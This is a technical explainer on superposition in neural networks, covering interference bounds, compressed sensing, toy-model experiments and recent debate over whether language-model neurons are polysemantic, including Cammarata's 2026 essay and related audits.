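*h* = *Wf* = *f*₁*w*₁ + *f*₂*w*₂ + *f*₃*w*₃ + …

Here *h* is the *m*-dimensional stream vector, and *f* lists the values of *d* features. The columns of the matrix *W* are the features' directions *w*₁, *w*₂ and so on, each of length 1.

### Interference between random directions

The simplest way to read feature 1 is to project the vector onto its direction:

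*w*₁ · *h* = *f*₁ + (*w*₁ · *w*₂)*f*₂ + (*w*₁ · *w*₃)*f*₃ + …

The first term is the right answer and the rest is interference. Suppose the directions are random. We can rotate the space so that *w*₁ lies along the first axis, and then *w*₁ · *w*₂ is the first coordinate of *w*₂. The squares of the *m* coordinates of *w*₂ sum to 1, so by symmetry each square averages 1/*m*. Two random directions therefore typically overlap by about 1/√*m*, which is 0.016 when *m* is 4,096.

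If *k* other features are active with value 1, the interference is a sum of *k* such overlaps. Their signs are random, so they partly cancel. Their variances add up to *k*/*m*, so the interference has a typical size of √(*k*/*m*). With 100 active features in 4,096 dimensions, this is about 0.16. The readout is then 1 for an active feature and 0 for an inactive one, give or take 0.16 in both cases.

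Whether this is good enough depends on how many inactive features there are. A threshold of 0.5 is 3.2 standard deviations above zero, and about 1 in 1,500 readings on a bell curve exceeds that. With 40,960 features, a single text would produce about 28 false alarms alongside its 100 real features. Halving the number of active features to 50 reduces the expected false alarms to about 0.1. The number of active features matters far more than the total, since doubling the total only doubles the false alarms.

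These figures assume that every active feature has the value 1. A feature with a value of 0.1 would disappear in the interference from 100 strong features.

### The best possible arrangement

Training might find better directions than random ones, but the Welch bound limits how much better. For any *d* directions of length 1 in *m* dimensions, the largest overlap (ignoring its sign) is at least

√((*d* − *m*) / (*m*(*d* − 1)))

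The proof starts with the table of all dot products, *W*ᵀ*W*, which has *d* ones on its diagonal, so its eigenvalues sum to *d*. At most *m* of them are nonzero, because the directions live in *m* dimensions. The sum of the squared eigenvalues equals the sum of the table's squared entries, and it is at least *d*²/*m*, its value when *m* eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero. Subtracting the *d* ones on the diagonal leaves at least *d*(*d* − *m*)/*m* for the squared overlaps. There are *d*(*d* − 1) overlaps, so their average square is at least (*d* − *m*)/(*m*(*d* − 1)), and the largest square is at least the average.

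For three directions in a plane, the bound is 0.5, which the 120-degree arrangement reaches. In *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026) note that a set of directions reaches the bound only if it is an equiangular tight frame, in which all pairs overlap equally and the directions cover the space evenly.

For 40,960 directions in 4,096 dimensions, the bound on the largest overlap is about 0.015. Random directions have a largest overlap of about 0.1, because a few of the more than 800 million pairs happen to overlap unusually strongly. But typical interference depends on the average squared overlap, and with random directions it is within about 5% of the minimum. Choosing the directions carefully can reduce the largest overlaps, but it cannot reduce the typical interference from 100 active features much below 0.15.

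The Welch bound levels off at 1/√*m* as more features are added, so it sets no maximum number of directions. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) gives a simple way to count how many fit. The chance that two random directions overlap by more than μ is at most 2exp(−*m*μ²/2), so we can draw about exp(*m*μ²/4) of them before we should expect a pair to exceed that limit. In 4,096 dimensions, this allows 28,000 directions if no overlap may exceed 0.1, and 6 × 10¹⁷ if the limit is 0.2. Because a reader has to handle sums of directions, these counts alone don't show that a model could store almost any number of features, although people often cite them for that claim.

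### Two features in one dimension

How much a reader recovers also depends on which operations it can use. Take two independent binary features, each active with probability *p*, and store them in one number as *h* = *f*₁ − *f*₂. Their directions are opposite, so they overlap as much as possible.

A linear reader estimates *f*₁ as a constant plus a multiple of *h*. Each feature has variance *v* = *p*(1 − *p*), so *h* has variance 2*v*, and the covariance of *f*₁ with *h* is *v*. The best linear reader explains a share of the variance in *f*₁ equal to the squared correlation, *v*²/(*v* × 2*v*) = 1/2. The same holds for *f*₂. Making the features rarer does not help, because this share does not depend on *p*.

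A ReLU reader estimates *f*₁ as ReLU(*h*) and *f*₂ as ReLU(−*h*). It is right when neither feature is active and when only one is. If both are active, *h* is 0 and the reader misses both. This happens with probability *p*², so the mean squared error for each feature is *p*², and the share of variance explained is

1 − *p*²/(*p*(1 − *p*)) = 1 − *p*/(1 − *p*)

This is 0.89 at *p* = 0.1 and 0.99 at *p* = 0.01. Whenever *p* is below 1/3, the ReLU reader beats the linear one, and storing both features this way gives a smaller total error than storing one perfectly and always guessing the average for the other.

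The linear result holds more widely. Shi and colleagues show that if *d* features are uncorrelated, have equal variance and are stored in *m* dimensions, the best linear reader can explain at most *m*/*d* of their total variance. This limit is 1/2 for two features in one dimension and 10% for 40,960 features in 4,096 dimensions.

This is consistent with the earlier estimate that a threshold finds 50 active features with almost no false alarms. A feature that is active on 50 out of every 40,960 texts has a variance of 0.0012, and interference from 50 active features has a variance of 0.012, ten times as much. By explained variance, the raw projection is worse than always predicting zero, because it makes a small error on each of the many texts where the feature is absent. A threshold removes these errors. A poor score from a linear probe therefore does not prove that a feature is missing from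 the stream.

### Readers that search for a sparse explanation

A more powerful reader estimates all the features together. Compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse lists from fewer measurements than entries, offers several ways to do this. One of them, basis pursuit, picks the list of feature values with the smallest sum of absolute values among all those that would produce the observed vector.

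The earlier example with "French", "dog" and "question" spaced 120 degrees apart shows the difference. When French and dog were both active with value 1, the ReLU reader gave each only half its true value. The three directions sum to zero, so the lists of feature values that produce this vector are (1, 1, 0) plus any multiple of (1, 1, 1). If features are never negative, the correct list, (1, 1, 0), has the smallest sum. If they can be negative, the search picks (0, 0, −1) instead. When all three features are equally active, they cancel out and the search fails too.

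Basis pursuit is much more reliable in high dimensions. With suitable directions, such as random ones, it exactly recovers every list with at most *k* nonzero entries, using a width proportional to *k* log(*d*/*k*). The directions need a property called restricted isometry, which means that the directions in every small group are nearly perpendicular to one another.

A single transformer layer does not carry out such a search. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, cites a proof that transformers can implement such iterative methods, and suggests that language models could therefore pack features too densely for a one-step reader to recover. The proof does not show that trained models use these methods.

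### Reading every combination of features

Each layer first multiplies the stream by a matrix, so the number of features it can use directly depends mostly on how many can be read linearly. Garg and colleagues point out that a vector can be a weighted sum of feature directions (linear representation) without the features' values being recoverable by a fixed linear map (linear accessibility).

A vector with width proportional to *k*² log *d* is wide enough for one linear map to read all *d* features to within an error ε, for every combination of at most *k* active features with values between −1 and 1. No arrangement of the features can achieve this with a width less than about (*k*²/log *k*) log(*d*/*k*), provided *d* is larger than 5*k*³/ε². The required width therefore grows nearly quadratically with the number of features active at once, but only logarithmically with the total number of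 features.

Garg and colleagues show that this width is enough by choosing random directions whose overlaps are all smaller than ε/*k*. The interference from *k* active features then cannot exceed ε, even if every overlap has the same sign.

The proof in the other direction is harder because a feature may have one direction for writing and another for reading. For example, suppose a model writes "French" along (1, 0) and "dog" along (1, 1). These directions overlap heavily, but reading along (1, −1) for French and (0, 1) for dog recovers both values exactly. Interference depends on the dot product between one feature's reading direction and another's writing direction. Garg and colleagues use a theorem about matrix rank to show that these dot products cannot all be small in a narrow vector. Any large enough group of features must contain a pair that interferes by more than ε/*k*, so some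 feature receives this much interference from at least 2*k* others. At least *k* of those interferences have the same sign, and activating those *k* features together pushes the error past ε.

They also construct an extreme case in which all the writing directions are nearly parallel, yet every feature remains readable. This is possible only if the writing and reading vectors can be long. If their lengths stay close to 1, each feature's two directions must nearly coincide, and different features must be nearly perpendicular. The extreme case matters when measuring overlaps between writing directions in a language model, because large overlaps need not cause interference.

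Adding a bias and a ReLU to the linear reader does not reduce the required width by much. The ReLU never reverses the order of two readings, so if an inactive feature can have a higher reading than an active one before the ReLU, no threshold will separate them afterwards. In the example with *h* = *f*₁ − *f*₂, the ReLU reader scored well only because the score averaged over texts, and the combination it gets wrong was rare.

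### Reading almost every combination

Vompa asks for less. Choose any combination of *k* features, then draw the directions at random. If the vector has no other noise, the projections of all *d* features will be within ε of their true values with probability at least 1 − δ, as long as

*m* ≥ (2*k*/ε²) ln(2*d*/δ)

The width now grows in proportion to *k* instead of *k*². Vompa notes that the same growth appears in the theory of hyperdimensional computing, which includes Plate's holographic scheme.

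For 40,960 features in 4,096 dimensions, with an error below 0.5 and a 99% chance of success, Vompa's formula allows 32 active features. The construction by Garg and colleagues, which must work for every combination of active features, guarantees only 4. With a million features, the limits are 26 and 4. Both formulas are conservative. For 40,960 features, the bell-curve estimate allows about 38 active features. This estimate agreed well with Vompa's simulations in up to 512 dimensions when failures were rare.

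The two results are consistent, because "almost every combination" still leaves out a huge number of combinations. There are more than 10¹¹⁰ ways to choose 32 features from 40,960. One combination that fails consists of the 32 features whose directions overlap most with the direction of an absent feature. The overlaps are all positive, at about 0.054 each, so they add up to a readout of 1.7 for the absent feature. Ten such features would be enough to exceed the 0.5 threshold.

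Ivanitskiy and colleagues find the same gap when the readout adds a bias and a ReLU and only has to detect which features are active. If the active features are random, the readout works for a number of them proportional to *m*/log *d*. If an adversary chooses them, that number falls to about √(*m*/log *d*) for random directions and √*m* for equiangular tight frames.

| Reader | What it must recover | Width needed (constants omitted) |
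|---|---|---|
| One linear map | Every combination of *k* active features, within a fixed error | Between (*k*²/log *k*) log(*d*/*k*) and *k*² log *d* |
| Linear map, bias and ReLU | Which features are active, in every combination | At least (*k*²/log *k*) log(*d*/*k*) |
| One linear map, random directions | Almost every combination, within a fixed error | *k* log *d* |
| Basis pursuit, suitable directions | Every combination, exactly | *k* log(*d*/*k*) |

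For a language model's ordinary work, reading almost every combination correctly is probably the more relevant standard, since a model can still work well despite an occasional misreading. Rare failures matter more for safety, because an attacker would look for unusual combinations. Vompa mentions "Christmas in July" as an unusual combination that a reader should still handle. Elhage and colleagues found that, as superposition formed, their toy networks became more than three times as vulnerable to small perturbations designed to confuse them.

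The logarithms in the table allow the number of features to grow exponentially with the width only if *k* stays fixed. If each feature is active on a fixed share *q* of texts, adding features also adds active ones. Elhage and colleagues put *k* = *qd* into the compressed sensing bound and find that the number of features can then grow only in proportion to the width, with at most about 1/(*q* log(1/*q*)) features per dimension. Ignoring an unknown constant, this limit is about 4 if each feature is active on a tenth of texts and about 145 if it is active on a thousandth. An exponential number of features is possible only if most of them are extremely rare.

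All of these results concern storing and reading features. A layer that also has to compute new features from the stored ones may need considerably more width.

### What trained toy networks do

The bounds describe what a good arrangement could achieve, but training might not find one. Elhage and colleagues tested whether it does in *Toy Models of Superposition*, the 2022 paper that started most of the current work. They trained networks that were small enough to inspect completely, using artificial data whose true features they knew in advance.

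Each input is a list of feature values. A value is 0 with probability *S*, and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list *x* into a shorter vector *h* = *Wx* and then tries to rebuild it as

*x*′ = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*h* + *b*)

where *b* is a list of learned biases. The same matrix both writes and reads. Training minimises the squared error, Σ *I*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ)², summed over features and averaged over inputs. The weight *I*ᵢ sets how important each feature is.

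*Toy Models of Superposition* describes an experiment with 5 dimensions and 20 features, each 0.7 times as important as the one before. When every feature was always active, the network gave the five most important features a dimension each and dropped the rest. A version without the ReLU did the same at every level of sparsity. With the ReLU, the network stored more features as they became sparser. At first it placed pairs of less important features in opposite directions, as in *h* = *f*₁ − *f*₂. At higher sparsity, even the most important features shared dimensions.

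Opposite directions work so well because the interference between them adds little to the loss when features are very sparse. Almost every input with any active features then has only one. On these inputs the ReLU zeroes all negative interference, so only positive overlaps add to the loss, and a small negative bias can remove the weak ones too. The network can therefore represent additional features with almost no increase in loss. Inputs with several active features still cause errors, but they are rare.

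Elhage and colleagues trained networks with two features and one dimension, varying the sparsity and the importance of the second feature. The networks either dropped the second feature, stored it opposite the first, or gave it the whole dimension, with mostly sharp boundaries between these outcomes. A calculation comparing the three solutions predicted similar boundaries. The paper describes a phase change because the best solution switches abruptly at each boundary, where two solutions have equal loss.

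They then gave 400 equally important features to a network with 30 dimensions. To measure what share of a dimension each feature received, they used

*D*ᵢ = |*w*ᵢ|² / Σⱼ (ŵᵢ · *w*ⱼ)²

where ŵᵢ is *w*ᵢ scaled to length 1, and the sum includes *j* = *i*. A feature perpendicular to all others scores 1. A feature in an opposite pair scores 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2, and one in a 120-degree triangle scores 1/(1 + 1/4 + 1/4) = 2/3. The scores clustered at exactly such fractions, with others at 3/4 for tetrahedra, 2/5 for pentagons and 3/8 for square antiprisms (a cube with its top face twisted by 45 degrees). The network had divided its space into small perpendicular blocks, each with a regular shape inside and no interference between blocks.

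Given enough room, the networks stored correlated features, which often occur together, in perpendicular directions. With less room, they placed these features side by side, and with too little room for that, they merged them into one. Features that never occur together tended to take opposite directions.

This was strong evidence that ordinary training can produce superposition, and several outside researchers quickly replicated the main results. But the networks were trained only to copy their input through a narrow layer, and the data was constructed to have sparse features. Elhage and colleagues expected superposition to occur in real models too, but they were much less sure about the geometry, which they thought might be partly specific to the toy model.

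### What later theory changed

The published paper includes comments from other researchers, some of which correct it. Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved the case of two features and one dimension exactly, leaving out the bias. When both features are important and often active, the best network can give them nearly the same weight, about 0.71, so that it stores their sum and cannot separate them. The original calculation omitted this solution. McGrath also found that one of the changes between solutions is gradual, which explains a blurry area in the published diagram.

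*Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) treats the dimensions as a limited resource divided among features. Its model uses a quadratic nonlinearity in place of the ReLU, and Shi and colleagues explain that it measures each feature's share with the same quantity as *D*ᵢ. The shares sum to at most the number of dimensions. In this model, features share dimensions only if extreme values are more common than on a bell curve, which is typical of sparse features. The favoured arrangement is often one large block instead of many small shapes, so the polygons depend on the details of the network.

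*Spectral Superposition* (2026) explains where the polygons come from. Trained toy networks use nearly all of their dimension budget. The paper proves that when a network uses the whole budget, its features must split into groups in separate perpendicular subspaces, and the directions in each group must form a tight frame, such as a triangle or pentagon.

Large networks look more like the random directions at the start of this section. In *Emergent phases of superposition*, Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) trained the 2022 model with 10,000 equally important features, on average 50 of them active. In narrow networks, some features received directions of substantial length and the others had almost zero length, although nothing in the data distinguished them. As the width grew, the share of features represented rose smoothly to 100%. Even the narrow networks represented more features than they had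 dimensions.

The smooth rise is consistent with the abrupt changes reported in 2022, because each individual feature can still switch abruptly between being represented and not. The critical width, at which every feature is represented, grows roughly as *E* log(*d*/*E*), where *E* is the average number of active features. For this experiment the expression comes to about 265, though the true value also includes a constant. Apart from that constant, the critical width matches the one from compressed sensing, even though the network reads the features with a single ReLU step. The two can match because training minimises the average error and does not require the network to read every combination of active features correctly.

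To predict the loss, Guo and colleagues treated the interference as random noise whose variance is the product of the number of active features, their average squared value, and the average squared overlap from the Welch bound. The predictions closely matched the loss of the trained networks. This is good evidence that √(*k*/*m*) describes the interference in networks that have learned their directions, at least when the features are independent. Above the critical width, the loss falls in proportion to 1/*m* and rises roughly with the square of the number of active features. When some features are more frequent than others, the network represents the frequent ones first and gives them more space.

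Features of real text are correlated. According to *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026), overlap can even help when features tend to occur together, because each one's contribution to the other's reading is then usually right. In its experiments, the network arranged features with a circular pattern of correlations in a circle when it had fewer than 6 dimensions. With more dimensions, it arranged them in pairs pointing in opposite directions, and as the number of dimensions approached 12, it gave every feature its own direction. Noise estimates based on random directions could therefore be too high for a model that uses correlations, though they may still apply to unusual combinations of features.

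### Overlap that arises by accident

In all of these models, features overlap because dimensions are scarce. *Incidental polysemanticity*, a preliminary report (also a workshop paper, *What Causes Polysemanticity?*), shows that neurons can mix features even when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own.

Its network resembles the 2022 model, but with no biases and at least as many hidden neurons as features. During training, a penalty on the hidden activations pushes every weight towards zero with equal force. The benefit of representing a feature pushes its weights up in proportion to their size, so large weights grow and small ones vanish. The neuron that happens to start with the largest weight for a feature usually ends up representing it alone.

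With *d* features and *m* neurons, two features have the same strongest neuron with probability 1/*m*. There are about *d*²/2 pairs of features, so about *d*²/(2*m*) pairs collide. In half of these collisions, the two weights have the same sign, and interference pushes at least one feature off the neuron. In the other half, the signs are opposite, so the output ReLU keeps the features apart and both stay. This predicts about *d*²/(4*m*) polysemantic neurons, which for 256 features is 64 in a layer of 256 neurons and 4 in a layer of 4,096. Experiments over this range of widths roughly confirmed the formula. Removing nearly all collisions by adding width therefore takes a number of neurons comparable to the square of the number of features.

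The training data never contained two features at once, so features could share a neuron without interfering with each other. A reader commenting on the report predicted that the effect would shrink greatly, perhaps to zero, if features sometimes occurred together. The research team agreed that this should be tested, but argued that most unrelated features rarely occur together in practice. The experiment also penalized activations, which is unusual in modern networks.

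The mechanism depends on the neurons' axes, so it applies more naturally to MLP neurons than to the residual stream, whose axes are mostly arbitrary. However, two features that share a neuron with opposite signs also have opposite directions, and a rotation cannot change that. To show that a model is short of dimensions, researchers would therefore have to find more readable features than the layer has dimensions, because some feature directions can overlap even without a shortage.

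## Checking whether a trained model is tangled

Counting readable features is easy in a toy network because its designers chose the features. Nobody has a list of the features in a trained language model, so researchers rely on indirect measures. For the residual stream, they have often counted tokens, and by that measure the stream looks crowded. For MLP neurons, they judge whether the texts that make each neuron fire have something in common. Several studies from late 2026 found that these neurons, which had looked very mixed, are much easier to interpret than most researchers had believed.

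Both findings could be right. At each token, the stream has to hold everything from earlier layers that a later layer may need. The neurons of an MLP block hold only what that block is computing, and they outnumber the stream's dimensions. Features are also more likely to line up with neurons than with the stream's coordinates. A model could therefore pack its features tightly in the stream and unpack some of them in each MLP block.

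### More tokens than dimensions

The smallest GPT-2 model has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and a residual stream of 768 dimensions. Its unembedding matrix has one row for each token, and a token's score is the dot product of its row with the final residual stream vector. At most 768 rows can be perpendicular to one another, so most of them have to overlap. If every token counts as a feature, the model must be using superposition.

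But tokens may be combinations of a smaller number of features. "Cat", "cats" and "dogs" could share directions for animals, plurals and capital letters. In principle, 16 yes-or-no features are enough to give each of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens its own pattern, because 2¹⁶ is 65,536. A model that kept those 16 features in perpendicular directions would have overlapping embedding rows but no superposition.

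Predicting a single token takes even fewer dimensions. Two are enough if all 50,257 rows are placed at equal angles around a circle. A stream vector that points at one row has a larger dot product with that row than with any other, so if the vector is extremely long, the model gives that token nearly all the probability. In two dimensions, however, the model could not divide the probability between two tokens on opposite sides of the circle. The width a model needs depends on the variety of predictions it has to make, and vocabulary size is a poor measure of that need.

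Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, examined the last matrix in open models from four families (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia), ranging from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They scaled every row to length 1, computed the dot product of every pair of rows, and averaged the squares. The average fell roughly in proportion to 1/*m*, where *m* is the model's width, though the data were noisy and they did not fit a line. If the average were exactly 1/*m*, the typical overlap between two rows, measured as the square root of that average, would be 0.036 at a width of 768 and 0.011 at 8,192.

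Geometry explains part of this result. When there are many more rows than dimensions, the argument behind the Welch bound shows that the average squared overlap cannot be much smaller than 1/*m*, whatever the rows represent. But if all tokens were combinations of the same 16 perpendicular features, the average would stay above about 1/16 however wide the model was. The measurements therefore suggest that wider models spread their tokens over the extra dimensions. They do not show that there are more features than dimensions, because tokens built from 768 perpendicular features could have equally small overlaps.

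Liu and colleagues classify these models as being in "strong superposition" because every token's row has a length well above zero, so the model has not dropped any token. These lengths have a simpler explanation, which the researchers partly suggest. A row of zeros would give a token a score of 0 in every context. To make a rare token unlikely, the model needs a row that gives it a negative score in most contexts, even if the token does not correspond to any feature worth storing.

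Their other evidence comes from how the loss, the model's average error in predicting the next token, changes with the model's width *m*. In their toy networks, the loss fell in proportion to 1/*m* when the network stored all features with some overlap, almost regardless of how common each feature was. When the network stored only the most common features, the loss depended on the features' frequencies. If the frequency of the *i*-th most common feature is proportional to 1/*i*^α, with α greater than 1, the loss from the features left out falls as 1/*m*^(α − 1). Token frequencies in real text have an α close to 1, so if models stored only the most common features, widening them would hardly reduce the loss.

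To compare this with real models, Liu and colleagues fitted the equation

*L* = *C*/*m*^*a* + constant

to the models' losses on four collections of text, with a separate constant for each pairing of a model family with a collection. They found an exponent *a* of 0.91 ± 0.04. From published figures for DeepMind's Chinchilla models they inferred 0.88 ± 0.06. Both are close to 1, as superposition predicts, and far from 0.

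This favours superposition if tokens are the features that matter. If the relevant features are more abstract and their frequencies fall off with an α of about 1.9, the account without superposition also predicts an exponent of about 0.9. Wider models also tend to have more layers. The number of parameters in these families grew roughly as width to the power 2.5, so the fit cannot separate the benefits of width and depth. Liu, Liu and Gore expect the two parts of the loss to shrink at similar rates, but they have no formula for the depth-dependent part.

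The Decoder's *MIT study explains why scaling language models works so reliably* also concludes from this work that the error caused by cramped representations would disappear once a model was as wide as its vocabulary. That follows only if tokens are the only things the model has to represent. In a middle layer, the stream may also hold the topic of a passage, who did what to whom, or a half-finished calculation, and none of these has a row in the last matrix. Overlaps between rows also don't show how many features are active at once, and that number limits capacity much more than the total number of features does. These results are therefore some evidence about the model's last step but very little evidence about layer 20.

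### Signs in the raw coordinates

In *The Signs Were Always There*, Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang (2026) tested how much information the signs of the stream's raw coordinates carry. In four models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, they replaced every number in the final stream vector with 1 or −1 according to its sign. The last matrix still kept between 56% and 94% of its accuracy, measured with the model's top five predictions. When they moved the same signs to random positions, accuracy fell to zero.

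They also looked for individual coordinates that respond to a concept. For each of 175 concepts, such as animals, emotions or professions, they chose 50 tokens by hand and ran each token through the model on its own. They scored a coordinate as

(1 + |*p* − *q*|)/2

where *p* is the share of the concept's tokens for which the coordinate is positive, and *q* is the same share for the rest of the vocabulary. A useless coordinate scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. In a middle or late layer, the best coordinate for a concept scored between 0.85 and 0.88 on average, depending on the model. With random sets of 50 tokens, the best coordinate rarely scored above 0.65.

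A single coordinate therefore carries readable information about a concept, but it is a poor detector. For example, a coordinate positive for 90% of animal words and 15% of all other tokens scores 0.875, yet in a vocabulary of 150,000 it would be positive for more than 22,000 non-animal tokens. Combining many coordinates works far better. Nalagatla and colleagues took a vote across all coordinates scoring at least 0.75, and the concept's own tokens almost always received more votes than other tokens.

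This probably doesn't mean that the coordinates have meanings of their own, except perhaps to a small extent. If we choose axes at random, two vectors separated by an angle θ have the same sign on about 1 − θ/180° of the coordinates, which is half for perpendicular vectors and two thirds for vectors 60 degrees apart. The signs therefore approximately preserve the angles between vectors whichever axes we use, so similar tokens will have similar sign patterns in any distributed code. The comparison with random token sets shows only that the concept has a direction, because the tokens in a random set have no direction in common. To show that the direction favours the model's own axes, we would have to repeat the measurement on the same stream after a random rotation and compare the results.

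The intervention results also fit distributed storage. Reversing the signs of a concept's coordinates while the model was running made the concept's words much less likely, but only when more than about 200 to 500 coordinates were reversed together. Reversing random coordinates had no effect. The coordinates that best revealed a concept were also almost unrelated to the ones that best made the model produce it, with rank correlations between 0.01 and 0.11.

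Their automatic search found 422,645 concepts in the stream of Gemma 3 4B, which has 2,560 dimensions. A typical concept used 44 coordinates. If the mean is similar, each coordinate took part in more than 7,000 concepts on average. These counts don't by themselves establish superposition on a huge scale, because the concepts are clusters of tokens with similar signs, and a modest number of features can combine into a very large number of clusters. Counting tokens has the same weakness.

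### The cat-and-car neuron

Evidence that neurons mix unrelated things came first from image models. The best-known example is neuron 4e:55 in InceptionV1, an image classifier Google built in 2014. The neuron responds to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. *Zoom In*, a 2020 paper, used it to show that a network may put unrelated concepts in the same neuron. Nick Cammarata, who co-wrote the paper, has since changed his mind about that.

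In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread the classic examples. On this reading, the neuron that responds to cats and cars detects V shapes, such as a cat's pointed face or the front of a car seen at an angle. It also responds to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, and round shapes suppress it. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, a revised version of the essay clarified that the neuron still detects cats and cars, which have the V shape in common.

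The V shape explains more images than "cats and cars" does, which is some reason to believe that explanation. It also removes the main reason for thinking that the network combined cats and cars arbitrarily. But this neuron alone does not distinguish cats from cars, so a later layer needs other information to determine whether the picture shows a cat.

*Zoom In* also described a circuit in which a car neuron seemed to spread its information over a set of dog neurons in the next layer. Researchers took this to be superposition, with the network storing the car feature in the dog neurons so that a later layer could read it out. Cammarata reports that no later neuron reads that combination. This is a more serious objection than the V shape, because features in superposition must still be readable. The paper contained no other circuit of this kind, and Cammarata knows of no other published example.

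Researchers were also pessimistic because they could interpret almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer. Cammarata retrained the model with ordinary architectural improvements that others had designed to help deep layers learn. The model size and training data stayed the same, but 99% to 100% of the last layer's neurons became easy to interpret. A shortage of neurons therefore cannot have caused most of the difficulty in interpreting that layer.

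Cammarata then trained versions over a 300-fold range of sizes. The smallest versions had coarser neurons. For example, a small network had one neuron for many kinds of car, while a larger one had separate neurons for different kinds. If a shortage of neurons caused unrelated features to share them, the smallest versions should have been the most mixed instead.

This counts against arbitrary packing, but less decisively than it may seem, because the toy networks in *Toy Models of Superposition* also merged features that often occur together when they lacked room to store them separately. One would expect "sedan" and "hatchback" to merge in this way. The theory's more distinctive prediction is that unrelated, rare features will share a neuron, and Cammarata reports not seeing this in the retrained networks. An image classifier with 1,000 categories may also have far fewer rare features than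 a language model, which would make it a relatively easy case.

Cammarata proposes that most of the remaining mixing comes from recursive generalisation, in which a neuron extends during training from what it already detects to something related, and from there to something else. One language-model neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might conclude that its first and last meanings were unrelated. Researchers can test this explanation by saving copies of a model during training and checking whether each new meaning grows out of an earlier one.

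Other neurons may look mixed because the person inspecting them has missed what their inputs have in common. *I Can See Everything*, a commentary by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes an example from the essay. A neuron in a frontier language model fired mostly on "pr", but also on apparently random strings in web addresses and on some Bengali. The strings were encoded text that, once decoded, also contained "pr" words.

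### What counts as one job

The essay's main evidence on language models is a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B. A neuron's activation in this model can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and Cammarata treats the two signs as separate "poles". About 90% of poles had one main function, often with minor related ones. Another 7% had two related functions, and 2% to 4% were not yet understood.

Counting each neuron's positive and negative poles separately makes the neurons look less tangled than counting whole neurons would. Suppose a neuron is positive for French text and negative for dogs. Each pole responds to one feature, so the audit would record two clean poles. But the neuron stores both features in superposition as *h* = *f*₁ − *f*₂, an arrangement that toy networks often learned for sparse features. Even an error-free audit of poles cannot detect this form of superposition.

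The result also depends on what counts as one job. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*, Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the essay defines a single meaning too loosely and that several of its examples still look polysemantic. He called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability".

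Cammarata concedes part of this. The percentages depend on the layer's depth and on how many weak activations the audit includes. One neuron fires strongly on Donald Trump and weakly on MAGA hats and people around Trump. Another fires strongly on the Titanic and weakly on other voyages and steam engines. Whether each neuron has one job or several is partly a matter of taste. Some apparent extra jobs were errors in the audit, which used only the text before a token and so missed that the Titanic neuron often fires when "boat" is about to come next. In smaller samples that Cammarata examined more closely, about 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures when judged by their strong activations.

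"Most neurons have one job" is a different claim from "few neurons combine things for no reason." The first depends heavily on how a job is defined, and Nanda's objection applies directly to it. The second is less sensitive to the definition and is the one that matters for the dispute about superposition. But people are good at finding connections after the fact, so a better test is to write the description first and check whether it predicts when the neuron will fire.

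OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023) used GPT-4 to write an explanation for every neuron in GPT-2. GPT-4 then predicted each neuron's activations from its explanation, and the explanation was scored on how well the predictions matched the real activations. By the project's most generous measure, only 1.7% of neurons were interpretable. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that Cammarata, who started the project, has now returned to GPT-2 XL, the largest version, and judges that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons have one main meaning.

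| | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons examined in GPT-2 XL | All 307,200 | Random sample of 500 |
| Question | Does a written explanation predict the activations well? | Does the neuron have one main meaning? |
| Who or what judged | GPT-4 | Cammarata, with modern AI tools |
| Share that passed | 1.7% | About 70% |

The two columns measure different things. A neuron can have a single meaning that GPT-4 failed to describe in 2023, and it can have an accurate description that still predicts its weaker activations badly. The neurons themselves have not changed, since the model is the same in both columns, and sampling error is too small to explain the difference, since with 500 neurons the 70% is uncertain by only about 4 percentage points. The popular comparison between 1.7% and 90% is worse, because it also changes the model and counts poles instead of neurons. Better tools probably account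 for a large part of the increase, but nobody can say how large without running the 2023 test again with current models.

### Whether descriptions predict what neurons do

The essay's companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), comes closer to such a test. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which each MLP block consists of many small networks called experts and a router chooses a few of them for each token. They had AI agents experiment on individual neurons and write a description of each.

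They then gave the descriptions to another model, which was 95% accurate at telling passages where a neuron fired from random text. This test is fairly easy because even a vague description such as "sport" would separate most passages about football from random text. In a harder test, the researchers switched a neuron off, which damaged the model's predictions, and then replaced its strong activations with values simulated from the description. This repaired 73% of the damage that the method could have repaired. They could also use the descriptions to write texts that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

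Tigges and colleagues trace which earlier neurons make a neuron fire and which later neurons use its output, then group these pathways into "modes". Most neurons had either one mode or one that was far more important than the others. A neuron for Colorado, for example, had a rare second mode for tornadoes. Some neurons were genuinely polysemantic. Grouping neurons by how the model uses them improves on judging whether texts look similar, because two texts that seem unrelated to a person may lead to the same step in the computation.

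Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, focused on what neurons write to the stream. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B fires for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and John, the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it makes the model more likely to output "John", although the neuron looks clearly polysemantic if judged by its inputs. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at the same time in about 1% or fewer of the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled.

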